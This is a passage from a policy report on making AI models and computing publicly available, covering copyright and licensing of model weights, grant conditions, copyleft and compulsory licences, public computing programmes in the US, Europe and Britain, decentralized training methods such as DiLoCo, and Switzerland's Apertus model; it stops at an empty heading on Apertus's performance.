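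Weights may also contain other people's copyrighted work. Researchers have extracted passages of books from some language models almost word for word. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can easily extract it. Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic in such cases but had no clients in the field as of July 2026. If courts accept this test, a developer could infringe other people's copyright by publishing its weights, even if it owns no copyright in them itself.

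### What licences are worth without copyright

The licences on open-weight models depend on the developer owning something it can license. If it doesn't, breaking the terms is not copyright infringement, and the developer has to sue for breach of contract. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Henderson and Lemley point out that people regularly repost models with the terms changed or missing, so someone who downloads such a copy may not have agreed to anything.

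Some American courts also refuse to enforce contracts that forbid copying something copyright doesn't protect. Terms that ban competition are even weaker. Even when a company owns a copyright, courts have refused to let it sue for infringement if its licence tried to stop customers from competing. By late 2024 no developer had done more than suspend accounts to enforce its terms.

In the United States, therefore, published weights may already be fairly close to common property, whatever their licence terms. But the same legal weakness would make it harder for a developer to keep a model common by requiring everyone to share their modified versions. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) finds no agreement on whether ordinary open-source licensing can govern weights at all.

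A lack of copyright protection does little to make a closed model available, since outsiders still don't have the file containing its weights. They could copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, but the developer could sue customers who broke its terms or cut off their access.

### Attaching conditions to public money

A government that funds a model can make publication a condition of the grant. This usually needs no new law, because agencies already set terms for their grants. The EU's Horizon Europe research programme, for example, requires open access to papers and asks that data be "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". A grant agreement could require the developer to publish the weights, training code, data documentation and checkpoints under a named licence by a set deadline. A government that buys a custom model could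 put the same terms in the purchase contract.

The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 makes private ownership the default by letting American universities and companies keep the patents on inventions they make with federal money. The funding agency keeps "march-in rights", which allow it to make the owner license an invention to others in certain cases, such as when the owner is not bringing it into use or when public health requires it. In the Act's first four decades no agency used this power, despite several requests over the price of medicines. March-in rights also cover only patentable inventions, which probably excludes model weights, and a patent licence would not oblige the owner to hand over the weights file.

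American defence contracts are a better precedent for projects with mixed funding. When a contractor develops software partly at public expense, the government normally gets the right to use and share it for government purposes for five years, and after that for any purpose. Officials wrote this rule for ordinary software, so it may not cover model weights. The contract also has to require the contractor to deliver the software, because the government needs a copy before it can share it.

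Grant conditions like these bind only those who take the money. A university consortium that depends on public computers will probably accept them, but a company with revenue like Anthropic's would hardly publish its best model for a research grant. The conditions can therefore keep publicly funded models open, but they do little to open the models that worry people most.

### Copyleft for models

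Copyleft reverses the usual purpose of copyright. The owner of a program lets anyone use and change it, provided they share adapted versions on similar terms. According to Bot Populi, a website on digital policy, the aim is to keep adding to the stock of material that everyone can use.

*The Case for Contextual Copyleft* (Shanklin, Hine and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending copyleft to AI. Under its Contextual Copyleft AI licence, a developer that trained a model on the licensed code would have to open the model. According to Digital Watch's *Yale proposal targets transparency gap in AI development*, this means making key information about the model's architecture and training data freely available. The licence would bind anyone who trained on the code after its owners adopted the new terms, but copies already released under older licences would keep those licences.

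The proposal works only if developers need permission to train. In the United States, they don't need it if training is fair use, the doctrine that allows some copying without the owner's consent. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the start-up Ross Intelligence, which had used material derived from the legal database Westlaw to develop an AI search tool. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls this the first American appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Madigan (2026), who writes for a lobby group that represents copyright owners, sees the ruling as bad news for companies being sued over generative AI in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. But the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling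 May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. The wider question of whether AI training is fair use was still open in early November, as Williams (2026) reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

In the EU, exceptions for text and data mining allow much of the copying done to train models, and a developer covered by an exception does not need to accept a licence. *Share Alike and ML*, a study of copyleft under EU law, lists this as one of three basic difficulties for copyleft, along with tracing who used what and deciding whether a model is an adaptation of its training material. Programmers could opt out of commercial data mining and then offer their code on copyleft terms, though research organisations may ignore these opt-outs.

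A court would also have to treat the model as an adaptation of the code. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) supports this by arguing that weights can be seen as a compressed version of the training data. Henderson and Lemley doubt that a model qualifies, because American law requires an adaptation to be substantially similar to the original, and a model rarely is. The extraction test that Lemley and Cooper expect would probably limit claims to programmers whose code the model can readily reproduce.

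Uncertainty about copyleft is already affecting cautious developers. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a mainly Dutch training dataset whose makers assumed that a model might legally be an adaptation of its training data. They left out all text under Creative Commons "ShareAlike" terms, which require adaptations to carry the same licence, so that developers could use the data commercially. A copyleft licence could produce fewer open models than its supporters hope if careful developers avoid the code while others train on it and wait to see whether anyone sues. Even a programmer who won in court might get damages or an order to stop using the code, rather than the release of the model's weights.

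### Compulsory licences

A compulsory licence lets people use protected material without the owner's agreement, usually for a fee that a public body sets. American copyright law has such licences for recording new versions of published songs. The best-developed proposals for AI concern training data.

García, a law professor writing in the competition journal ProMarket, worries about deals such as the one between OpenAI and the publisher News Corp, reportedly worth $250 million over five years. If large developers buy exclusive access to good archives, smaller ones cannot afford to train on them. Under García's proposal, an exclusive deal could last for a limited time, perhaps six months. After that, any developer could license the archive at a rate set by law, deliberately a little worse than the parties could negotiate for themselves. The owner could avoid this licence by not signing exclusive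 deals.

That would stop one rich developer from getting exclusive access to an archive, but a publisher could still offer it to everyone at a price only rich developers can pay, or refuse to sell it at all. Developers who got the data would also have no duty to publish the models they trained on it.

In December 2025 an Indian government working paper proposed a broader scheme, in which AI developers would pay a share of their revenue to registered copyright owners. An essay on Bot Populi objects that this leaves out much of what models learn from, such as Wikipedia, public-domain books and publicly funded research. It proposes a levy on commercial AI services instead, with some of the proceeds going to public models and computing. Research and the development of open models would be exempt. The levy would redistribute some of the money from AI but would not change who owns the models.

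A compulsory licence for the models themselves would be harder to design. Such licences work well for patents because a published patent already describes how the invention works, and a competitor lacks only permission to use it. With a closed model, the law would also have to require the developer to hand over the weights, and probably to provide some technical help. Antitrust settlements have occasionally included similar terms. In 1956, AT&T agreed to license its existing patents free of charge and supply technical information. But a government would first have to bring an antitrust case against the developer, and no country seems to have a general compulsory licence for model weights.

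### Publication after a fixed period

A law could require developers to publish the weights of a commercial model some time after its release, much as patents and copyrights expire. It would apply to every developer above some size and, unlike the other routes, would release the weights to everyone. No legislature appears to have adopted such a rule.

The main difficulty is choosing how long a developer may keep a model closed. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to develop and earns $100 million a month above its running costs. It takes ten months to recover the development cost, so a six-month limit would make the model a bad investment, while a two-year limit would allow a profit. But the best open models are only months behind the best closed models available to the public, so after two years the law would mostly release models that open ones had long since overtaken. Those releases would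 still interest safety researchers and historians of the technology. The rule would matter much more if companies such as Moonshot stopped publishing weights.

### One model under each route

Suppose an American company spends $100 million developing a model, $30 million of it from a federal grant. It trains the model partly on copyleft code and partly on a newspaper archive to which it has exclusive rights. It then sells access through an API and keeps the weights private. A university laboratory that played no part in the project wants a copy of the weights.

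| Route | What the laboratory could get | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Release condition in the grant | Whatever the grant lists, including the weights | Possible now, if the agency wrote the condition in advance |
| March-in rights | At most a licence to a patented invention | In force, but probably does not cover weights |
| Contextual Copyleft | Information about the model and its data, if the code's owners enforce the licence | Proposal |
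| Compulsory data licence | The newspaper archive, for a fee, after about six months | Proposal |
| Compulsory model licence | The weights, for a fee, if the law also orders their delivery | No general law |
| Publication after a fixed period | The weights, once the period ends | No law |

If the agency forgot to include a release condition, the laboratory would have little legal basis for demanding the weights. Federal grant rules let the government obtain and publish data produced under a grant, but the company could argue that weights are not data under those rules, or that its own $70 million paid for them. Only the agency could use this right, and the laboratory could only ask it to do so. A well-drafted condition would therefore cover the whole model, however small the public share of the funding, and would let outsiders request the files directly.

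### Is there a right to AI?

In *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?*, Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue that access to AI should be a right, mainly because models learn from knowledge the public produced, so limiting access to people who can pay privatises a common inheritance. They compare AI with public libraries, which let everyone read regardless of income. They also expect companies to ration access as energy and network capacity run short, and want the right of access to include protection for future generations from excessive energy use.

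Their estimate of future demand is extreme. It assumes that 1.47 billion phones each send 60 requests a second at peak times, or about 88 billion a second. Rationing is still a problem for a right of this kind, because each request uses chips and electricity that somebody has to pay for. A government could meet a right of access by giving everyone a modest allowance on a hosted service, without any developer publishing its weights.

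This right is currently an aspiration. Crowcroft and colleagues acknowledge that the EU's AI Act places duties on providers but does not guarantee anyone access. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics calls for equitable access, but it does not bind governments. The closest binding text, a 1966 international covenant, recognises everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, but its text does not require a company to share a particular invention. The United States signed the covenant but never ratified it.

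The Digital Public Goods Standard is also voluntary. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, a group backed by the United Nations, uses it to recognise open software, data and AI systems that support development goals. A project must meet nine requirements, including an open licence, clear ownership and steps to prevent harm. A company whose project fails goes without the label but faces no other penalty. But a funder could make the standard binding on projects it funds by writing it into the grant.

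### Compensation, treaties and dangerous models

A government that forced a company to publish an existing model would probably have to pay for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. Monsanto had given regulators data about its pesticides. The Court thought that disclosing the data could be a taking if the company had submitted it while the law promised confidentiality, but not if it had done so after Congress changed the law. A publication rule would therefore be less likely to require compensation if it applied only to future models. In the example above, if the company expected another $80 million in profit, but only $20 million after publication, it could claim about $60 million, twice the grant.

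Advance notice might not be enough. In a 2015 case about raisins, the Court refused to treat permission to sell an ordinary product as a special benefit to which the government could attach such conditions, and it distinguished raisins from dangerous pesticides. A government could reply that frontier models are more like pesticides, but stressing a model's danger would weaken the case for giving everyone its weights. Vagle says it is unclear whether weights are speech, so the company might also argue that the rule compels it to speak.

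International agreements set further limits. Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, a compulsory patent licence must normally follow an attempt to negotiate, provide adequate payment to the owner and mainly supply the domestic market, but published weights cannot be kept in one country. Exceptions to copyright must be confined to special cases and must not conflict with the normal use of a work. García's licence is narrow and includes payment to the owner, which should help it meet this test, but publishers could argue that selling archives to AI developers is now a normal use. TRIPS also requires countries to protect trade secrets, and several newer trade agreements stop governments from demanding source code as a condition of selling software, though it is uncertain whether those clauses cover weights.

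The most serious objection to compulsory publication is that a mistake cannot be undone. A rule with a fixed date would require developers to release a model even if testers had just found that it could help someone make a biological weapon. Shanklin and colleagues accept that open models carry a greater risk of misuse, and say their licence would need separate safety regulation alongside it. From January 2027, by contrast, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft and tampering, as Nee describes in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*.

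A safety exemption would reduce the danger but give developers a reason to exaggerate how dangerous their models are. An independent body would therefore have to test the models with their safeguards removed. Grant conditions are the easiest to adapt, because the funder can require these tests before it pays the last instalment. If a model failed, the agreement could require its weights to be sent to a secure public facility, where approved researchers could study them.

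## Where would independent researchers get the computing power?

A researcher who obtains a model's weights still needs chips to study them, and far more to train a comparable model. Most universities have very few. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) surveyed academic AI researchers in April 2024 and found that a typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Between 70 and 80 percent used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, inference and training small models. Only 17 percent had tried training a model of under a billion parameters from scratch.

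*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) found that 85 percent of survey respondents had no budget for cloud computing, so few could rent computing power. Several complained about long waits for their own institution's machines. The survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and university Slack channels, so its sample is not representative, and some universities have since bought better hardware. But OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, so even if the survey understated researchers' computing power a hundredfold, they would still have far less than OpenAI.

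### How much does a frontier model cost to train?

The *International AI Safety Report* found in January 2025 that the cost of training the best models had been growing two- to threefold a year, and projected that it could pass $1 billion by 2027. Developers rarely publish their actual costs, but a rough estimate is possible. An H100 chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training, and a well-run job achieves perhaps 40 percent of that. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's SB 53, would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

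Four H100s would need about 2,000 years to do the same work. The calculation leaves out staff, data and the experiments that precede a final training run.

Universities have therefore almost disappeared from lists of leading models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models that Epoch AI compiles by hand. Of the 95 models on it from 2025, 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between companies and universities, and one from a university alone. The list for 2024 had none from universities. Epoch AI includes models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or are widely cited, so the list misses a lot of useful academic work on smaller models.

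It is harder to establish whether the shortage of chips makes academic research worse. For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 6,517 papers from 2022 to 2024 and surveyed 229 lead authors. Papers that used more computing tended to get more citations. That could be because chips make research better, but well-funded groups also attract experienced researchers and publicity. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on a study of papers from leading conferences on language processing.

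How much computing power researchers need depends on the question they want to answer. The tampering and data-filtering experiments needed only fairly small models, but running Kimi K3 even once takes at least 20 H100s, five times what the typical survey respondent could use.

### The National AI Research Resource

The main American response is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It shares other organisations' computers and owns no large supercomputer itself. Researchers and educators at American institutions submit a short proposal describing their project and the resources it needs. Reviewers consider whether the project suits the programme, the team can carry it out and the request is reasonable. Successful applicants get a fixed amount of time on a government-funded supercomputer, or credits for a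 company's cloud or models, usually for up to a year.

The donors include some of the companies whose power the programme is supposed to balance. At the launch, Nvidia promised about $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered a smaller amount in credits for its models. NSF now counts more than 25 private partners. These gifts are useful, but credits for a closed model do not include access to its weights. A company can also stop giving, which is a problem for researchers who want to publish criticism of it.

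*Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators, from all 50 states, with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts over 800 research projects. Neither figure shows how much computing each team got or what the teams discovered. An average of about 360 teams and educators a year is small for a country with thousands of university departments that could use AI.

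The pilot was due to end in January 2026, but NSF is turning it into a permanent programme. In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center, which will run a NAIRR operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The operations centre will coordinate the organisations that supply computing, build a single website where researchers can find and request it, and provide training and support. A historian or biologist who has never used a supercomputer may need these services to benefit from free computing time.

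The award is worth $7 million a year, and it pays for coordination rather than chips. If the centre spent all of it on chips, it could rent about 400 H100s around the clock. In October 2026, Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* put planned capital spending for the year at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. At that rate, the four companies together would spend $7 million roughly every five minutes.

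That comparison is a little unfair to NAIRR, since the companies are building data centres for paying customers worldwide, and NSF pays for supercomputers through other programmes. A better yardstick is the plan a federal task force published in January 2023. The task force estimated that a full NAIRR would need $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $430 million a year, most of it for computing and data.

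NAIRR also has no law of its own. It began under an executive order from President Biden, and the pilot continued after President Trump revoked the order. The CREATE AI Act would give NAIRR a permanent legal basis within NSF, and a non-governmental organisation chosen by competition would run it. ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource* reports that two senators from each party reintroduced the bill on 29 April 2026, after supporters in the House introduced a version in 2025. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. Even if it passes, Congress would have to provide the money separately.

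Researchers who depend on a public programme can lose support for political reasons. Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* reports that NSF began terminating large numbers of grants in April 2025, after government investigators judged that the grants focused too heavily on diversity. Some of them funded work on detecting deepfakes. A law would make NAIRR harder to abolish but would not stop officials from favouring some subjects over others.

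### New York, California and Britain

Unlike the federal programme, New York bought machines specifically for academic AI. It did so through Empire AI, a consortium of public and private universities and the Simons Foundation, a research charity. The consortium started in 2024 with more than $400 million in public and private pledges, which later rose above $500 million. Its first computer, Alpha, was running at the University at Buffalo by the end of 2024, and it planned a much larger one, Beta. Only researchers at member institutions can use them.

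SB 53 also provides for a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that California apparently has not yet built. The consortium would have to work out who gets access to the cluster, which would preferably belong to the University of California. The consortium's report is due by 1 January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

Britain's AI Research Resource has two main machines. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, cost about £225 million and opened fully in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips. Dawn, in Cambridge, has about a thousand Intel chips. Academics and smaller companies can apply to use them for free, and AISI has priority access. Isambard-AI is among the largest public AI computers in the world, but OpenAI was using about 300 times as much computing power at the end of 2025.

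Government support for the British programme has also been unsteady. In August 2024 a new government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including £500 million for the research resource. The following year the same government promised to expand the resource's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

### Europe's AI factories

The European Union has the largest public programme outside the United States and China that researchers can already use. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, an EU body that buys supercomputers together with national governments, has selected 19 "AI factories". Each combines a supercomputer with data services, training and expert help. Another 13 "antennas" offer similar help in places that rely on a factory elsewhere. *High-Performance Computing AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026), a EuroHPC presentation from March, reports that €2.6 billion has been raised for the factories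 and antennas. It lists 15 new supercomputers and one major upgrade, which should increase Europe's AI computing capacity fivefold. The largest factories should have around 25,000 advanced chips each.

Several of these machines are still on order. The most powerful one running, Germany's JUPITER, placed fifth in the November 2026 TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. An upgrade to Italy's Leonardo entered the list for the first time, and Alice Recoque, in France, should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The ranking uses a test of conventional scientific computing, and many companies never submit their AI clusters, so fifth place is less impressive than it sounds.

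According to the access rules of LUMI, the EuroHPC supercomputer in Finland, small AI companies can use the factories for free, while other businesses pay for what they use. A beginner can get a small allocation within two working days. The "Fast Lane" offers up to 50,000 GPU-hours for at most three months, and approval takes four working days. Companies that need more have to wait for one of several deadlines a year.

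Scientists can apply for AI projects through a separate route, where review takes about a month and allocations last a year. Requests for the largest allocations, which are open to all kinds of science, take six months to review. Training compute for notable models has been doubling about every five months, so it can more than double during the six-month review.

The table below converts some of these amounts into operations, again assuming H100 chips that run at 40 percent of their maximum speed and cost $2 an hour.

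| Computing | Chip-hours | Value | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four chips for a week | 672 | $1,344 | 1 × 10^21 |
| One full Fast Lane allocation | 50,000 | $100,000 | 7 × 10^22 |
| What $7 million would rent | 3.5 million | $7 million | 5 × 10^24 |
| SB 53's threshold for a frontier model | 69 million | $139 million | 1 × 10^26 |
| A 25,000-chip factory for a year | 219 million | $438 million | 3 × 10^26 |

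The largest factories could therefore train a model above California's threshold in about four months, but that run would use as much computing time as 1,400 Fast Lane projects. Which use a public body chooses will depend on whether it wants to help as many researchers as possible or to create a rival to the leading companies. The factories' access rules mostly favour the smaller projects, which seems right for research. As a result, the factories are unlikely to produce a frontier model unless a government reserves a factory for that purpose.

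### The gigafactories

The European Commission is responding to this shortage with plans for much larger sites. On 30 July 2026 EuroHPC asked for bids to build up to seven "AI gigafactories". According to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), four would have at least 75,000 advanced chips each and three at least 100,000 each. All seven together would have at least 600,000 chips, probably newer and faster than the H100. EuroHPC expects each site to cost €4 billion to €5 billion.

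*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* (Stan, 2026) gives a headline total of about €30 billion, of which €10 billion would come from the EU and its member states and €20 billion from private investors. But the EU has committed only €1 billion from its current budget, which the participating states must at least match. A further €4 billion depends on the next EU budget, which begins in 2028 and has yet to be agreed by governments.

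The EU and the states would promise in advance to buy computing time at the gigafactories once the sites were running, so that the builders could borrow against a guaranteed income. The public would not own the sites. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17 percent of the cost of a site's computing equipment. If the states matched that maximum, public bodies would cover about a third of the cost and get a guaranteed share of the computing time, and the operator would sell the rest.

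Bidding for the AI gigafactories has gone slowly. The first deadline was 12 November, but in October EuroHPC moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids did not necessarily mean a lack of interest, since companies often submit large bids at the last moment. In November EuroHPC extended one of the competition's two parts again, to 4 February 2027, because some governments had not finished approving their share of the money (EuroHPC JU, *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). At least one group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, has declared its interest (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

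EuroHPC originally planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have the sites working within 18 months. Even on that schedule, researchers could not use a gigafactory before the second half of 2028.

### Who gets the public's money?

Critics of the European plans object that much of the money will go to the companies that already dominate AI. A paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, argues that when the public sector buys chips for the gigafactories, it is "bankrolling" Nvidia's product plans and committing Europe to one way of building AI. Techzine's *EU’s €20B AI gigafactory plan faces growing backlash* reports that 18 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission how relying on a single chip supplier would make Europe less dependent.

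The Commission has since signed letters of intent with AMD and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, according to The Decoder. The public supercomputers LUMI and Dawn already use AMD and Intel chips, respectively. But AMD and Qualcomm are American too, and buying from more brands would do little to reduce the dependence on TSMC. Researchers who switch brands may also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips.

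The large American cloud companies could benefit as customers. Open Future points out that the tender lets them act as "anchor customers", whose early contracts help make a site profitable. They could keep control of the services they run there, which need not meet the site's rules on European sovereignty. Bidders that start with a few large customers must have a plan, with deadlines, for attracting a broader group of European customers. But if European demand doesn't appear, an operator with loans to repay will have a strong reason to renew the American companies' contracts.

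A second paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung describes a problem it calls "handover blindness". European developers train models on public machines such as Leonardo and LUMI, then rent computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run the models for users. American companies therefore earn the lasting income from inference on models that the public paid to train. The gigafactories are supposed to provide inference as well, which could reduce the problem if their prices are competitive.

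These objections matter more for Europe's industrial ambitions than for its researchers. A university does not need a European chip to study a model, and Nvidia can profit from the sale without having a say in which experiments the university runs. A public body that owns a machine can give time to people no cloud company would find worth serving. Researchers have more reason to worry that the gigafactories are privately owned, because the public controls only the hours it has bought. The gigafactories could therefore give researchers less secure access than the smaller AI factories do, despite having more chips.

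CEPS (2025), a Brussels think tank, proposes making the plan more useful by bringing computing power to places that already have talented researchers and requiring the gigafactories to work together as one cloud. It also wants AI factories to do technical safety work.

### Training one model at many sites

If no single public or academic centre has enough chips, several could train a model together, but ordinary training methods make this difficult. Each chip processes different examples and calculates how the model's weights should change, and the chips then combine their results before taking the next step. Combining them takes a fraction of a second inside a data centre, but between cities it can take far longer than the calculation itself.

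*DiLoCo* (2023), a paper from researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a way to communicate much less often. The name stands for "distributed low-communication" training, and each round works as follows:

1. Every site receives an identical copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data for several hundred steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with. The result is the accumulated change from all those steps.
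4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared model, which goes back to every site for the next round.

If *W* is the shared set of weights and *D* is the average change, the simplest update is *W* − *ηD*, where *η* sets how far the model moves. When *η* is 1, the new model is the average of the sites' copies. DiLoCo also uses momentum, so each update carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. This helps the model keep moving in directions that stay consistent from round to round.

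At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the changes to a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes, or 1,120 gigabits. A connection that carries one gigabit a second would take about 19 minutes to send them. If training takes 100,000 steps of 10 seconds each, or about 12 days of computing, sending the changes after every step would add three and a half years. Sending them every 500 steps would take 200 exchanges and add 2.6 days. Receiving the updated model also takes time, but the total would still be manageable.

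Developers can shrink the exchange further by rounding the numbers. At 4 bits per parameter, it would take less than five minutes. Developers can also send one part of the model while the chips continue training, so they spend less time waiting.

DiLoCo does not give exactly the same result as ordinary training. The sites' copies of the model drift apart while they train separately, and averaging their diverging changes produces a worse update than computing one together. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes this as a drawback of communicating less, and the problem grows with the number of steps between exchanges. The original experiments found only a small loss at 500 steps.

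Adding sites also makes training less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates from published tests that going from one site to eight has about the same effect as cutting the computing by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre to produce the same model. Nobody has tested the method with anywhere near that many sites.

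Basic DiLoCo also requires every site to hold the whole model. With common settings, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 terabytes, the memory of 14 H100s. A university cluster could provide that, but a volunteer's gaming computer could not. The company Pluralis Research has tried splitting a model's layers among participants instead, so that each needs less memory. This requires constant communication, but the company found a way to compress what participants send by up to a factor of 100.

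### How far could it go?

The best-known completed run produced INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect trained on a trillion tokens. The sites worked for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging their changes to the model. The whole run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, slightly fewer than one full Fast Lane allocation could provide on H100s. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest such runs used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 operations. The upper figure was about a thousandth of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. These runs included Nous Research's Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, and another company, Covenant AI, was already training a model with 72 billion.

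Participants can also share the later stage of training, when a model practises solving problems. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to train INTELLECT-2, starting from an existing model with 32 billion parameters. Most of the machines only generated attempted solutions, which a smaller group of machines used to update the weights. This suits slow connections because the machines generating solutions can use a slightly outdated copy of the model.

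The size of these runs has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends continued, these runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that they will, mainly because small organisations would struggle to gather enough chips. It uses Folding@home, a project in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, as one guide. A network as powerful as that project at its peak could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. A network with as much equipment as Bitcoin's, worth about $30 billion, could train a model at the frontier of late 2025.

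Bitcoin's network grew that large because it pays the people who run it. Volunteers who train an open model earn nothing unless somebody sells access to it, and the seller would have to compete with Moonshot and Z.ai. Epoch AI concludes that large decentralised training runs are technically feasible but unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade.

The largest companies can use decentralized training too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* outlines a training run that would draw 10 gigawatts across a dozen sites. A company that owns all its sites can connect them with dedicated fibre, so it would lose much less efficiency than strangers pooling their computers over the internet.

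Public computing centres are better placed than volunteers because they already have thousands of similar chips, good connections and staff. If their chips matched the H100, two of Europe's largest AI factories, with 25,000 chips each, could together perform 10^26 operations in about two months, plus some extra time for lost efficiency. Their directors would first have to agree to refuse all other users until the run finished.

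## What have publicly funded models achieved?

Developers have trained several large language models on public supercomputers. None matches the best commercial models, but some government offices and newsrooms use them for daily work, and outsiders can study in detail how the developers made them. One of the best documented is Apertus, which Swiss universities released in September 2025.

### What makes AI public?

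Sieker and colleagues judge how public AI infrastructure is by its attributes, functions and control. Its attributes are public if anyone can obtain, inspect and build on its parts. Its functions are public if it serves goals that society has chosen, often ones that companies neglect, such as good service in a minor language. Its control is public if the public governs, oversees, pays for or produces it. Meta's programming framework PyTorch does well on attributes but poorly on functions and control. Apertus does well on attributes and functions. It can be called publicly controlled because of who funded and built it, but ordinary citizens have no direct say in its design.

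Many supporters of public AI want a public option, a government-backed competitor that would give customers an alternative to private providers. It could also limit prices, because companies would find it harder to overcharge a government that can build its own system. According to a Vanderbilt proposal described by Sieker and colleagues, this would lower what private contractors charge.

The public option would also guarantee a basic service that no company or foreign government could withdraw. Antoine Bosselut, who co-leads the Apertus project, argues in Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants* that the developers of ChatGPT or Claude could cut off Switzerland overnight. The American order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 makes this more plausible.

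A public model that serves as a guaranteed baseline only has to be adequate, which is a lower standard than being good enough for customers to switch from a competitor. In an essay for the OECD's AI website, Sieker and colleagues advise governments not to build infrastructure that competes with commercial systems. But they also want public money to support "capstone" models as close as possible to the frontier, which would be far more expensive than an adequate baseline.

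### How Switzerland built Apertus

Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). They trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. Apertus has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training the larger model took 6.74 × 10^24 operations, about a fifteenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The main run used around 6 million chip-hours. Allowing for overheads, they think a team could repeat it in 90 days on 4,096 chips, or about 8.8 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the rental price used earlier for H100s, the computing would cost roughly $12 million to $18 million, excluding salaries, data preparation and smaller experiments.

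The budget covers more than one model. The research programme behind Apertus began in December 2023 with over 10 million chip-hours, and has CHF 20 million from the ETH Domain, the group of federal universities and research institutes, according to EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative*. Swisscom, the largest Swiss telecommunications company, contributes as a partner. The programme has since grown to over 800 researchers and 20 million chip-hours a year, according to EPFL's *A language model built for the public good*.

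The team set unusually strict rules for its data. It used only publicly available text and left out websites that had used a file called robots.txt to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. The team applied the January 2025 versions of these files to older collections too, so if a site had opted out in 2024, the team removed its pages collected in 2020. It then filtered out personal information and toxic material. The remaining 15 trillion tokens cover 1,811 languages, and about 40 percent of the text is not in English.

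The team also tried to stop the model from reciting its training data. Normally a model learns to predict every token in a passage. The "Goldfish" method skips a small, fixed selection of tokens when measuring the model's errors. The model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage, so its output tends to diverge from the original text when it starts to reproduce it.

### How good is it?

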